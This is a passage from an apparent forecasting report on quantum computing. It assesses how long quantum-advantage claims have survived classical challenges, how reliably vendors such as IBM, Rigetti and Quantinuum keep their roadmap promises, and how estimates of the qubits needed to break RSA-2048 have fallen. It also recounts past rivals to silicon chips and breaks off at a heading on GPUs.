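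That estimate assumed a chain-shaped tensor network, which is a poor fit for a three-dimensional magnet. *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (Tindall, Mello and colleagues, 2025) used a network with the same shape as the magnet, with one table per qubit. The links between tables have to represent the entanglement, but the process lasts only nanoseconds, so correlations cannot spread far and links with 8 to 32 possible values were enough. Computing time grew only in proportion to the number of qubits. The errors were smaller than the annealer's on two types of lattice and similar on a third. Tindall did many of the first calculations on a laptop, according to the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions* (2026).

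D-Wave (2026) insisted that its result stood because Tindall and colleagues had left out the largest problems, some of the measurements and the most highly connected lattice, called the biclique. Two later papers filled part of this gap:

- Sels (2026), in *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses*, reproduced the main statistics of the biclique at very low cost by treating the qubits as classical spins with random starting directions.
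- Wiersema (2026), in *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo*, roughly matched the annealer's accuracy on all four lattice types, at sizes with reliable reference data. Larger cubic lattices remained difficult. Wiersema was also a co-author of D-Wave's original paper.

Nobody has reproduced the full set of sizes and measurements, but little remains of the original claim that classical methods could not compete.

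Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, first made public in June 2025, is the exception in Hagar's count. The Willow chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs a qubit, and runs the circuit backwards to measure how far the disturbance spread. The review *Quantum Advantage* (2026) gives a time per circuit of 2.1 hours for Willow and 3.2 years for the Frontier supercomputer, about 13,000 times as long. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) reports that the method used to challenge D-Wave's claim fails here because the circuits create too much entanglement.

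Hagar cautions that an approximate method in Google's supplement would take only minutes to hours per circuit. Google excluded it because nobody can check its error at 65 qubits, the size of the main experiment. But Google could check Willow's values against exact answers only up to 40 qubits.

IBM and the software company Algorithmiq face a similar problem with their simulation of an irregular material. IBM (2026) stated in July that no classical method had given reliable results across the whole problem in the eight months since the problem's release. The classical methods gave conflicting results, so they could not provide a reference answer. The quantum results agreed within 0.03 across five variants of the test, but PostQuantum notes that the noise-correction step has no proven error bound. Quantinuum's October 2025 simulation of interacting electrons also remains partly unanswered,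 since a classical method from April 2026 handles only the case without interactions.

### Answers that anyone can check

To avoid such disputes, some teams build a check into the task. In October 2025, one group claimed an advantage with peaked circuits, which make one output string much more likely than any other. By April 2026, *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (2026) had described a classical simulation of those circuits. The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers*, a public record of claims and replies, lists a 49-qubit peaked circuit. IBM's quantum computer took 633 seconds to run it, plus 197 seconds of classical processing, while a single GPU took 38 seconds.

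The most prominent checkable claim came on 30 July 2026, when IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation on 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes. IBM's research director said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". The logical qubits offered limited protection against errors, because the team used another 27 qubits to detect errors and discarded every run with a detected error. A long calculation needs a machine that corrects errors and keeps running.

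Most of the circuit's operations were easy to simulate, which let the team measure its fidelity. It also contained 468 T gates, which usually make simulation hard. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, August 2026) calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs, and estimated that producing equally good samples would take under 11 minutes.

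Their method simulates the circuit along the line of qubits instead of forwards in time. The size of its largest table depends on the number of layers in the circuit, and the T gates don't add to it. With 70 layers, the table has 2³⁵ entries and fits on eight GPUs. IBM had found a classical method whose largest table has 2⁴³ entries, 256 times as many.

The experimenters then joined the ends of the line to form a ring of 64 qubits, which put the circuit beyond this method. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) reported a classical simulation of the ring in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*. Eight GPUs took 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer, and reached a fidelity of at least 0.908, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 0.349 for the hardware. Because the design required the T gates to be undetectable by the error checks,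 nearly all of them were towards the end of the circuit, where they add little to the computation needed to simulate it.

Within a week, the experimenters posted another version with 35 T gates in the first half. Qiu and colleagues' method cannot simulate it, but its guaranteed fidelity is only 0.162. Qiu and colleagues doubt that making a circuit checkable must always make it easier to simulate, though the structure that made the fidelity measurable did so in both circuits they simulated.

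### How long the claims have lasted

The table lists 21 claims by the date they first became public. A claim counts as matched once someone has calculated output of comparable quality on a classical computer in a practical time, even if the quantum computer was faster. For IBM and Chicago, the table counts only the circuit announced in July. A dash means the claim has no simple estimate in years.

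| Date | Experiment | Claimed classical time | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | Sycamore, random circuits | 10,000 years | Matched after 24 months |
| Dec 2020 | Jiuzhang, photons | 2.5 billion years | Matched after 30 months |
| Jun 2021 | Zuchongzhi, random circuits | 8 years | Open |
| Jun 2021 | Jiuzhang 2.0, photons | 6 × 10¹⁸ years | Matched after 23 months |
| Sep 2021 | Zuchongzhi 2.1, random circuits | 48,000 years | Open |
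| Jun 2022 | Borealis, photons | 9 billion years | Matched after 12 months |
| Apr 2023 | Google, larger random circuits | 10,000 years | Open |
| Apr 2023 | Jiuzhang 3.0, photons | – | Matched after 1 month |
| Jun 2023 | IBM, 127-qubit magnet | – | Matched within 1 month |
| Mar 2024 | D-Wave, disordered magnets | Nearly 1 million years | Disputed, largely matched |
| Jun 2024 | Quantinuum, random circuits, 56 qubits | – | Open |
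| Dec 2024 | Willow, random circuits | 10²⁵ years | Open |
| Dec 2024 | Zuchongzhi 3.0, random circuits | 6.4 billion years | Open |
| Jun 2025 | Quantum Echoes | 3.2 years per circuit | Open |
| Aug 2025 | Jiuzhang 4.0, photons | Over 10⁴² years | Open |
| Oct 2025 | Peaked circuits | – | Matched after 6 months |
| Oct 2025 | Quantinuum, electrons | – | Open, partly matched |
| Nov 2025 | Quantinuum, random circuits, 98 qubits | – | Open |
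| Nov 2025 | Algorithmiq and IBM, material | – | Open |
| Jul 2026 | IBM and Chicago, 70 qubits | – | Matched after 1 month |
| Jul 2026 | Qedma, RIKEN and BlueQubit, on IBM hardware | – | Open |

Classical computers have matched eight claims, twelve are open and one is in dispute. Among claims old enough to judge, they matched 4 of 19 within one year (21%), 6 of 9 within three years (67%) and 3 of 5 within five years (60%). The five-year figure is lower because it leaves out the claims from 2022 and 2023, most of which were matched quickly.

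A standard survival estimate also uses the younger claims, counting each one up to its present age. It gives a 24% chance of a match within one year and just over 50% within three, with a median time to a match of 30 months. Every first match came within 30 months, so the five-year figure is the same as the three-year one. If the D-Wave claim counts as matched in March 2025, the three-year figure rises to about 60%. One more old, unmatched claim would keep the estimate below 50%, and there would then be no median. The eight matched claims alone have a median of nine months, but that leaves out every claim that is still unmatched.

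The evidence that claims are lasting longer is weak. Classical computers matched three of the nine claims from 2019 to 2023 within a year, but only one of the ten from 2024 and 2025, or two if D-Wave's is counted. That difference could easily be due to chance. The type of task matters more. Only one of eight random-circuit claims has been matched, compared with four of five photon-based claims and three of eight others, with D-Wave's in dispute. A forecaster could start with a 50% chance that a new claim will still be unmatched after three years, and go higher for random circuits and lower for tasks with structure that a classical method could use.

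These experiments are good evidence that quantum computers can do real computations that are very hard to reproduce on classical computers, but very weak evidence about AI. The teams chose tasks that suited their machines, and random circuit sampling, which has the best record, has almost no practical use. It also avoids the problem of loading data, because the only input is a short description of the circuit. None of the 21 experiments trained or ran a modern AI model, so even a permanent advantage on one of these tasks should barely change the probability that quantum computers will speed up AI.

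## Hardware roadmaps and timing forecasts against what was delivered

A quantum speedup matters to AI only if someone builds a machine large enough to use it, so a forecaster needs to know how far to trust quantum-computing companies' target dates. Most of the large companies publish roadmaps, which list future machines with target years. *Quantum Computing Technology Roadmaps and Capability Assessment for Scientific Computing* (Camps, Rrapaj and colleagues, 2025) compares ten of these roadmaps for a US government supercomputing centre. Every company expected performance to grow exponentially over the next decade, by as much as nine orders of magnitude. The US Department of Energy was more cautious in its own 2024 roadmap, which puts large error-corrected machines 10 to 20 years away.

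### Promises and outcomes at seven companies

Quantum Outpost's *Vendor Roadmap Tracker*, last updated in May 2026, lists 92 dated promises by 12 companies. It counts 47 as delivered (six of them late), eight as missed and eight as softened, meaning that the company weakened or quietly dropped the goal. The company rows add up to 94 promises because IonQ's and Rigetti's each include one too many. By these rows, 63 promises had come due, and the companies had kept 41 (65%) on time. The table gives the counts for seven of the companies.

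| Company | Due | On time | Late | Missed or softened | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Google | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| IonQ | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rigetti | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PsiQuantum | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Quantinuum | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Some of these companies commit to much more specific schedules than others. IBM names a processor for almost every year. Google's roadmap has six milestones. It reached the first in 2019 and the second in 2023, but the other four have no dates, so Camps and colleagues had to assume three years between milestones.

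IonQ has one of the boldest schedules. It planned 64 qubits for 2025, 256 for 2026, 10,000 for 2027 and two million for 2030, nearly an eightfold increase each year on average. The two million physical qubits are supposed to form 80,000 logical ones. Krasnok (2026), in *What quantum computer to buy?*, notes that IonQ also reports "algorithmic qubits", its own measure of usable performance. An outsider can't compare algorithmic qubits directly with another company's physical or logical qubits.

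Camps and colleagues did not include Microsoft or PsiQuantum among the ten companies they compared. Microsoft wants to make qubits from an unusual state of matter that should resist errors. It announced such a chip in February 2025, but according to Quantum Outpost, nobody has independently replicated the physics behind it. PsiQuantum intends to go straight to a photonic machine with about a million qubits and has deliberately not demonstrated smaller ones in public.

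### Checking a sample

Quantum Outpost's *IBM Quantum* and *Rigetti Computing* list each company's promises. Neither list matches its own totals, and some of the verdicts are wrong. The IBM list credits the company with a 1,500-qubit chip called Nighthawk, but Nighthawk has 120 qubits (Dotson, 2026, *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*).

The IBM list also marks a promise of quantum advantage by 2025 as delivered late, based on the 127-qubit magnet simulation that classical computers matched within weeks. IBM evidently didn't consider the matter settled, because IBM (2026) said in a June announcement that it was "confident" its partners would demonstrate quantum advantage in 2026.

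A corrected sample has 22 promises from IBM, Rigetti and Quantinuum. It leaves out the 1,500-qubit entry and adds four promises for 2025 and 2026 from the tables by Camps and colleagues. One Rigetti promise combined a 32-qubit chip with quantum advantage, so it counts as two. The 95% intervals assume the promises are independent.

| Kind of promise | Kept on time | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
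| Qubit counts | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |
| Error rates and error correction | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| Usefulness | 1 of 7 | 14% | 3–51% |
| All | 11 of 22 | 50% | 31–69% |

IBM announced chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits in 2020 and delivered them on schedule in 2021, 2022 and 2023. It then dropped a 4,158-qubit system planned for 2025 and turned to smaller chips with fewer errors. Rigetti missed all four of its qubit-count targets. Its 32-qubit chip came a year late, its 84-qubit system arrived without the promised multi-chip design, and it postponed a 336-qubit system to 2027 or later. Its 108-qubit chip was due by the end of 2025, but Krasnok still described it as a goal in April 2026. Quantinuum promised 96 qubits for 2025, and its 98-qubit machine was running random circuits that November.

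The perfect score for error rates and error correction is less impressive than it looks, because the promises were modest. One was for an "improved" error rate, with no number attached, and another was for a single logical qubit. Rigetti's promise to bring two-qubit error rates below 1% is a borderline case, because Quantum Outpost gives 0.5% for the chip, while Camps and colleagues, using Rigetti's investor presentation, give 1%.

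Companies kept their promises about usefulness much less often than their promises about hardware. IBM never delivered a planned library of 1,000 applications, and Rigetti missed its targets for cloud revenue and quantum advantage. The only success was IBM's software for combining quantum and ordinary computing. The same gap appears within IBM, which kept eight of nine hardware promises on time but only one of three about usefulness.

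The sample is small, and two companies supply 21 of the 22 promises, so the uncertainty is wider than the intervals. Most of the outcomes also come from Quantum Outpost, though several have corrections from other sources. But the difference between the hardware and usefulness rates is probably real, because an engineering team can control what it builds but not whether a better classical method appears. The low rate for usefulness is more relevant to AI.

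### How a company can score 100%

Five companies in the tracker have kept every promise that has come due, but none had more than five due. A company with a 75% chance of keeping each promise would keep two out of two 56% of the time and five out of five 24% of the time. PsiQuantum's perfect score rests on two promises, so a forecaster can infer almost nothing from it about the million-qubit machine.

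A company can also protect its score by making easy promises or leaving out dates. Quantum Outpost notes that Quantinuum and Atom Computing, two of the companies with perfect scores, have less ambitious roadmaps than IBM. Quantinuum plans only to double its qubits between 2025 and 2027, from 96 to 192. It then plans to reach about 5,000 in 2029, a 26-fold increase in two years. Its record so far covers only steps like the doubling.

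Revised plans are harder to score. *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027* (Holwerda, 2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that IBM had planned to link nine Nighthawk processors in 2027 but now plans to link two larger ones. The new system would have 1,040 qubits, about as many as in the original plan. If it arrives on time, IBM will have met its original goal for qubits but not for linking many processors, which matters more for building much larger machines. In a demonstration this year, the links between processors had an error rate of 0.6%, six times IBM's target.

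Forecasters should record the original wording and date of each promise. They should give more weight to a company that has met several difficult targets than to one that has met a higher percentage of a few easy targets.

### DARPA's independent review

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has been checking the companies' plans since 2024. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative aims to determine whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose computing is worth more than it costs. In Stage A, a company describes a plausible machine and can receive up to $1 million. In Stage B, it can receive up to $15 million to produce a detailed development plan, including the main risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them. In Stage C, it can receive up to $300 million, and independent experts test its hardware.

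Executive Gov reported that 11 of the 15 initial participants advanced to Stage B. Rigetti was one of the four that did not. By October 2026, six companies were in Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Microsoft and PsiQuantum came from an earlier DARPA pilot programme.

Reaching Stage C is better evidence than a roadmap, because experts with no stake in the company have examined its plans in detail, but it does not mean that the machine will work or arrive on time. The stages also do not rank the companies. Google is only in Stage A, despite some of the best published results on error correction, and companies between contracts are not on the list.

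DARPA considers it "more likely than not" that at least one company will succeed by 2033, but this estimate gives little support to any particular company's date. If the six companies in Stage C had equal and independent chances, each would need only an 11% chance for the probability of at least one success to reach 50%. DARPA reasons similarly, arguing that different technologies face different obstacles.

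### A forecast that was right and wrong

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, made one of the few quantitative forecasts by people who were not selling a machine. They collected data on 39 superconducting quantum computers from 2007 to 2020 and extrapolated the records for qubit numbers and error rates. To combine the two, they defined "generalized logical qubits", an estimate of how many logical qubits a machine could support:

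*L* = *N* / [4 × log(√10 × *p*/*q*) / log(0.01/*p*) + 1]²

*N* is the number of physical qubits, and *p* is the error rate of two-qubit operations. *q* is the permitted error rate of a logical operation, which Sevilla and Riedel set at 10⁻¹⁸. The 0.01 is the approximate error rate below which error correction starts to help. The square of the expression in square brackets is the number of physical qubits per logical qubit in the surface code, a common method that spreads each logical qubit across a grid of physical ones. An *L* below 1 means the machine is too small or too noisy for even one logical qubit with error rate *q*.

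Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. At an error rate of 0.33%, taken here as an example, each logical qubit would need about 18,000 physical qubits, so Willow's *L* would be only about 0.006. Sevilla and Riedel set an *L* of 1 as their milestone for fault tolerance, the ability to keep errors under control during a long calculation. They gave less than a 5% chance of reaching it before 2026, and their median date was early 2030.

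But experimenters had already made logical qubits by then. Krasnok describes a Google experiment that stored one logical qubit in 101 physical ones, with an error rate of 0.143% per round of error correction. Making the grid of physical qubits larger reduced the errors, as theory predicts. Researchers have also run circuits with 48 logical qubits on neutral-atom machines, which hold single atoms in place with laser light.

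The two results conflict because of the permitted error rate. The formula gives very different answers for the same 105-qubit chip when *q* changes:

| Permitted logical error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical qubits on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 90 | 1.2 |
| One in a million | 1,180 | 0.09 |
| One in a billion billion | 18,000 | 0.006 |

Google's logical qubit failed about once in 700 rounds, so it would pass a test near the top of this table but fail one at the bottom.

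The forecast's score depends on how the event is defined. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. If the event is an *L* of 1, which did not happen before 2026, a 5% forecast scores 0.0025. The same forecast scores 0.90 if the event is "proof-of-concept quantum error correction", the phrase Sevilla and Riedel used to introduce the milestone, because that did happen.

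On their own measure, progress has been slower than they expected. Their best machine from 2019 had an *L* of 0.0063. Steady exponential growth to 1 by early 2030 would have required about 0.13 by the end of 2025. Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine reaches only about 0.03, given the 0.08% error rate that Quantum Outpost reports. It also uses trapped ions, whereas the forecast was for superconducting circuits. The forecast was too pessimistic about the first logical qubits and probably too optimistic about high-quality ones.

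Anyone writing a question for a forecasting platform such as Metaculus should therefore avoid terms like "fault-tolerant" and "logical qubit" unless the written rule that decides the outcome defines them. A better question would be whether a machine will run at least ten million operations on at least 100 logical qubits by a certain date, correcting errors as it goes instead of discarding faulty runs. The last condition excludes demonstrations like IBM's 70-qubit computation from July 2026.

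### Experts and the moving target of code-breaking

Code-breaking is the most common milestone for longer forecasts. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. Sevilla and Riedel gave this less than a 5% chance of happening before 2039, with a median date of early 2050. They also cite a 2019 survey by Michele Piani and Michele Mosca in which 22.7% of the experts considered such a computer likely or highly likely by 2030, and 50% by 2035. These figures are shares of experts rather than probabilities. If half the experts think an event is likely and the other half think it is nearly impossible, the average probability could be well below 50%.

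The National Academies were more cautious in 2019, calling it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a code-breaking machine within a decade. None of these dates has passed, so nobody can score the forecasts yet, but the size of the machine required has fallen sharply since they were made.

In 2012, a cryptographically relevant quantum computer was estimated to need about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney reduced it to under a million in 2025. By February 2026 it was 100,000, and that spring the start-up Oratomic lowered it to about 10,000, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. The estimate fell 100,000-fold in 14 years, and the fall did not depend on any change in existing hardware.

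These estimates assume different machines and different running times. Those from 2012, 2019 and 2025 use the surface code, in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, as in today's superconducting chips. The later ones use codes that need far fewer physical qubits but require distant qubits to interact. Oratomic's design does this by moving neutral atoms, which makes it slower.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubits × years |
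|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 18,000 |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Up to 19,000 |
| Oratomic, faster version, 2026 | 100,000 | 97 days | 27,000 |
| Oratomic, smaller version, 2026 | 10,000 | 120 years | 1.2 million |

The last column shows the number of qubits multiplied by the running time. That product has not fallen since 2019, so much of the apparent progress comes from using fewer qubits for longer. A calculation that takes 120 years is too slow to threaten bank accounts. The faster version is more worrying, but Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that it relies on more speculative assumptions about future hardware. The smaller version mostly combines components that laboratories have already demonstrated separately. The largest array of neutral atoms so far holds 6,100 atoms, and nobody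 has yet used it to compute.

Falling requirements can still make sceptical forecasts obsolete. Sevilla and Riedel assumed that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 4,100 very high-quality logical qubits. At an error rate of 0.1%, their formula gives 16 million physical qubits, close to the 2019 estimate. A sceptic who used that figure and correctly predicted the growth in qubit numbers could still be wrong by many years about when RSA-2048 could be broken, because 100,000 physical qubits might be enough. Google has set a 2029 deadline for moving its major systems to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break.

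A forecast of when quantum computers will help AI also depends on both hardware and algorithms. Hardware may arrive late while a better algorithm reduces what it has to do. But an algorithm that needs fewer qubits but runs more slowly is much less useful for AI than for breaking a stored message, because AI developers can already use fast classical machines.

### If Starling arrives on time

IBM's next major machine, Starling, is due in 2029. EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* reported in late November 2026 that IBM still planned for it to run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits. IBM advertises this as 20,000 times the operations of its existing systems. It is about 13,000 times the 7,500 operations that the chip IBM released in September 2026 can run.

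That would be a sharp break with the past. IBM's limit rose from 5,000 operations in 2024 to 7,500 in 2026, and at that rate a 13,000-fold increase would take 47 years. The roadmap that Camps and colleagues tabulated reaches only 15,000 operations in 2028, the year before Starling. The jump depends on error correction. Once physical errors are rare enough, adding qubits reduces logical errors exponentially, so a machine past this threshold can run far longer calculations. Google's experiment supports the principle for one stored qubit, but IBM has to make it work for 200 qubits while they are computing.

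IBM has committed more than $10 billion to quantum computing over five years and has made some hardware progress towards the plan. In August, it joined two cooling modules into a single cold environment, a step towards linking hundreds of chips (IBM, 2026). It repeated the 2029 date when it entered DARPA's Stage C in October (IBM, 2026).

IBM has kept eight of its nine hardware promises, which would suggest a high chance of delivering Starling, but none of those promises involved a comparable step. IBM set out its plan for Starling in June 2025. The National Academies' rule of thumb that a finished design takes 8 to 10 years to become a working system would point to 2033 or later. A reasonable starting estimate, based on judgment rather than a measured rate, is about a one-in-three chance that Starling meets its full specification by the end of 2029. A working prototype with a few dozen logical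 qubits in 2027 or 2028 should raise that estimate considerably.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI training runs had already passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 2025. If Starling arrives on time, each of its 100 million quantum operations would have to replace 10¹⁸ ordinary ones to do the same job. With a quadratic speedup, 100 million quantum steps replace only 10¹⁶ classical steps, which is ten billion times too few. A quartic speedup would replace 10³² steps, which is enough on paper, but only if each step needed just one operation and the data were already in the machine.

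Loading the data is the bigger obstacle. If loading one bit takes one operation, Starling could load at most 100 million bits in a run, or 12.5 megabytes. Ten terabytes of training text is 800,000 times as much. Starling's 200 logical qubits also leave no room for a large QRAM.

Starling would have enough logical qubits for Zhao and colleagues' memory-saving method, which needs fewer than 60 for their examples. In Markidis's nine-qubit test of that method, each sample took about 390 two-qubit operations. At that rate, Starling could process about 250,000 samples in one run, which might be enough for a first demonstration on real data. A larger problem would probably need more operations per sample, so one run would process fewer.

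## Earlier rivals to mainstream chips, and the GPU and TPU, which succeeded

Engineers were trying to replace ordinary silicon chips long before anyone built a quantum computer. A success rate based on the famous attempts would be biased, because people forget the projects that faded away. A fairer count starts from a list of attempts written before the outcomes were known.

From 2001 to 2015, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a joint forecast by chipmakers, suppliers and researchers, regularly listed devices that might extend or replace CMOS, the standard silicon transistor technology. The editors chose devices mainly by counting recent research papers, and they endorsed none of the devices they listed. ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures and Emerging Research Devices* (2001) warned that "very few memory research options yield practical memory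 devices".

### Counting the candidates

Counting each renamed entry only once gives 44 candidates: the five redesigned silicon transistors on the 2001 list, 25 logic devices, which do the calculating, and 14 memories. In the table, volume production means use in ordinary commercial products, not just in specialised instruments.

| Kind of candidate | Number | In volume production | Became mainstream |
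|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned silicon transistors (2001 list) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Later extensions of the standard transistor | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| More radical logic devices | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| New memories | 14 | 5 | 0 |

The redesigned transistors did best. From about 2004, Intel sold chips with strained silicon, whose stretched crystal lets electrons move faster. In 2012 it adopted the FinFET, in which current flows through a raised fin. Other companies produce transistors on very thin silicon layers, though for a smaller market. Silicon nanowires, one of the later extensions, reached the market in flattened form in 2022, when Samsung began making "nanosheet" transistors. ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2003) had listed nanowires 19 years earlier.

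None of the 19 radical logic devices, which include transistors that switch with single electrons, molecules or electron spins, reached volume production. Superconducting logic came closest. ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2005) dropped it from the list because it was already "in production", but only for specialised uses. Counting it as a success would make the rate 1 in 19.

The memories did better. Magnetic memory stores a bit in two magnetic layers, whose electrical resistance depends on whether they point the same way. Phase-change memory uses pulses of current to switch a material between crystalline and glassy states. Resistive memory typically grows and breaks a conducting filament inside an insulator. For seven memories, the 2001 and 2003 editions gave expected dates:

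| Memory | First listed | Expected | First commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 2001 | About 2004 | 2006 |
| Phase-change | 2001 | About 2004 | About 2010 |
| Nano-floating gate | 2001 | After 2005 | About 2011 |
| Single-electron | 2001 | After 2007 | None |
| Molecular | 2001 | After 2010 | None |
| Floating-body | 2003 | About 2006 | None |
| Resistive | 2003 | About 2010 | 2012 |

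Four of these forecasts named an approximate year. Three of the memories they covered arrived two to six years late, and the fourth never arrived. The fifth success among the 14 memories was spin-torque memory, a magnetic type that writes data with a current of electrons with aligned spins. It was added to the list in 2009 and reached the market in 2012.

ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2011) also singled out three technologies as likely to be ready for manufacture within five to ten years: spin-torque memory, resistive memory and carbon-based electronics. ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices Summary* (2013) repeated the forecast. Both types of memory are now in production, but carbon nanotube transistors are not. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did build a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 of them in 2019.

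Some new kinds of memory reached production but did not displace the established ones. ITRS's *Beyond CMOS* (2015) described the more mature new memories as commercially available "generally for niche applications", and a review by Si (2021) still called magnetic, phase-change and resistive memory "emerging". The most ambitious attempt was Optane, which Intel launched in 2017 to fill the gap between fast working memory and slower flash storage. Intel began winding it down in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

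Excluding the 11 improvements to the standard transistor leaves 33 rivals. Five of them (15%) reached volume production, and none became mainstream. If the cases were independent, a true success rate above about 9% would make zero successes in 33 unlikely. A common correction for small samples, which adds one success and one failure, gives 1 in 35. This rate, about 3%, is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a new kind of device will displace the mainstream one within 10 to 25 years. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the cases are related and a few recent entries may still succeed.

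This rate applies to devices with new physics. The GPU was not eligible for the list because it uses ordinary silicon transistors, arranged differently.

### Six projects that fell short

The count shows how often rivals fail, but individual projects give a better idea of why. These six are well known, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

IBM worked on a superconducting computer from the 1960s until 1983. It relied on Josephson junctions, thin barriers between superconductors that can switch in trillionths of a second but need cooling to about four degrees above absolute zero. IBM hoped it would be at least ten times as fast as silicon machines. The logic circuits worked, but the fast memory chips needed a redesign that would have taken about two more years. IBM concluded that silicon machines would have caught up too much by then for the project to justify its cost.

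Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost around $400 million. Its planners expected AI to work by logical inference, so they designed parallel computers to draw conclusions from stored facts and rules. The project built machines with hundreds of processors, but by then ordinary workstations were much faster, and few customers wanted the specialised software. Neural networks, which later dominated AI, need a different kind of calculation.

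Lisp machines were workstations with hardware designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research at the time. They had a market for a few years, and companies such as Symbolics sold them for tens of thousands of dollars each. The market collapsed around 1987 because cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp about as well.

HP's project failed at an earlier stage. In 2008 its researchers announced a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. In 2010 HP and the memory maker Hynix aimed to sell memristor memory by 2013. In 2014 HP announced The Machine, a computer built around a huge pool of this memory, and claimed six times the performance of existing servers for about an eightieth of the energy. The memristors weren't ready, so HP switched to ordinary memory in 2015, and its 2017 prototype had 160 terabytes of it.

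IBM's TrueNorth chip, announced in 2014, had a million artificial neurons that communicated through brief electrical spikes, and used only about 70 milliwatts. In 2016, IBM researchers used it to classify images nearly as accurately as the best conventional networks. But they had to train the networks on other hardware and adapt them to the chip's very coarse weights. TrueNorth never became a significant commercial product. IBM's later NorthPole chip also placed memory beside the processing circuits, but did not use spikes.

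Mythic stores a neural network's weights as electrical charge in flash memory cells. Each cell multiplies an incoming voltage by its weight, and the resulting currents add up on a shared wire, so the chip does a matrix calculation without moving the weights. Mythic advertised that its chips used as little as a tenth of the power of digital chips, but it ran out of money in 2022. New investors rescued it in 2023, and in December 2025 it raised another $125 million and claimed a hundredfold energy advantage over GPUs. It is still unclear whether the company will succeed.

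### Did the incumbent simply improve faster?

The usual explanation for these failures is that silicon improved faster than its rivals matured. This explanation fits the Lisp machines well. Silicon's progress was also an important part of IBM's decision to abandon Josephson junctions, and it contributed to the failure of the Fifth Generation project. But HP's main problem was that its new component didn't work well enough in time, and TrueNorth was poorly suited to the neural networks that researchers wanted to run. Mythic's difficulties were at least partly financial.

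For memory, the roadmaps support the usual explanation. ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2007) predicted that flash memory would reach definite limits "within the next several years". The 2011 and 2015 editions repeated the phrase, adding that it applied to flat designs. Meanwhile, manufacturers kept shrinking the flat cells and then stacked them in layers, so the new memories had to beat a product whose cost kept falling. A presentation by Micron (2013), a large memory maker, showed flash and ordinary working memory still improving, with resistive memory replacing small, specialised chips.

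Forecasts that silicon would stop improving were also too early for logic chips. In 2001, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors projected that CMOS scaling would end by 2016 with the 22-nanometre generation. Intel was selling 22-nanometre chips in 2012, and several more generations have followed, although their names no longer correspond to physical dimensions.

But on circuit speed, the incumbent barely moved and its rivals still lost. The table below gives figures that ITRS published in 2007.

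| Technology | Projected circuit speed | Demonstrated circuit speed |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 61 GHz in 2022 | 5.6 GHz |
| Nanotubes and nanowires | 61 GHz | 220 Hz |
| Single-electron transistors | 1 GHz | 1 MHz |
| Molecular devices | 1 GHz | 100 Hz |
| Magnetic logic | 10 MHz | 30 Hz |

The fastest desktop processors in 2022 ran at a little under 6 GHz, about a tenth of the projected speed. Although processor speeds had risen little in 15 years, rivals didn't come close to matching them. The nanotube figure was already out of date in 2007, since IBM had reported a circuit running at about 50 MHz the year before, but even that was a hundred times slower than silicon.

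Many rivals had defects that would have ruled them out even if silicon had stopped improving. In 2011, the ITRS noted that mechanical memory cells often failed after about 100 switching cycles. Single-electron logic had to be cooled to around 20 degrees above absolute zero to run complex circuits. Some early results on molecular memory turned out to come from metal filaments that had grown along the molecules. Similar filaments, made on purpose, became the basis of resistive memory.

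A forecaster should therefore separately estimate the risk that the new device never works reliably at scale and the risk that it does, but only after mainstream chips have overtaken it. Projecting the growth of mainstream chips helps estimate only the second risk.

### How GPUs came to AI

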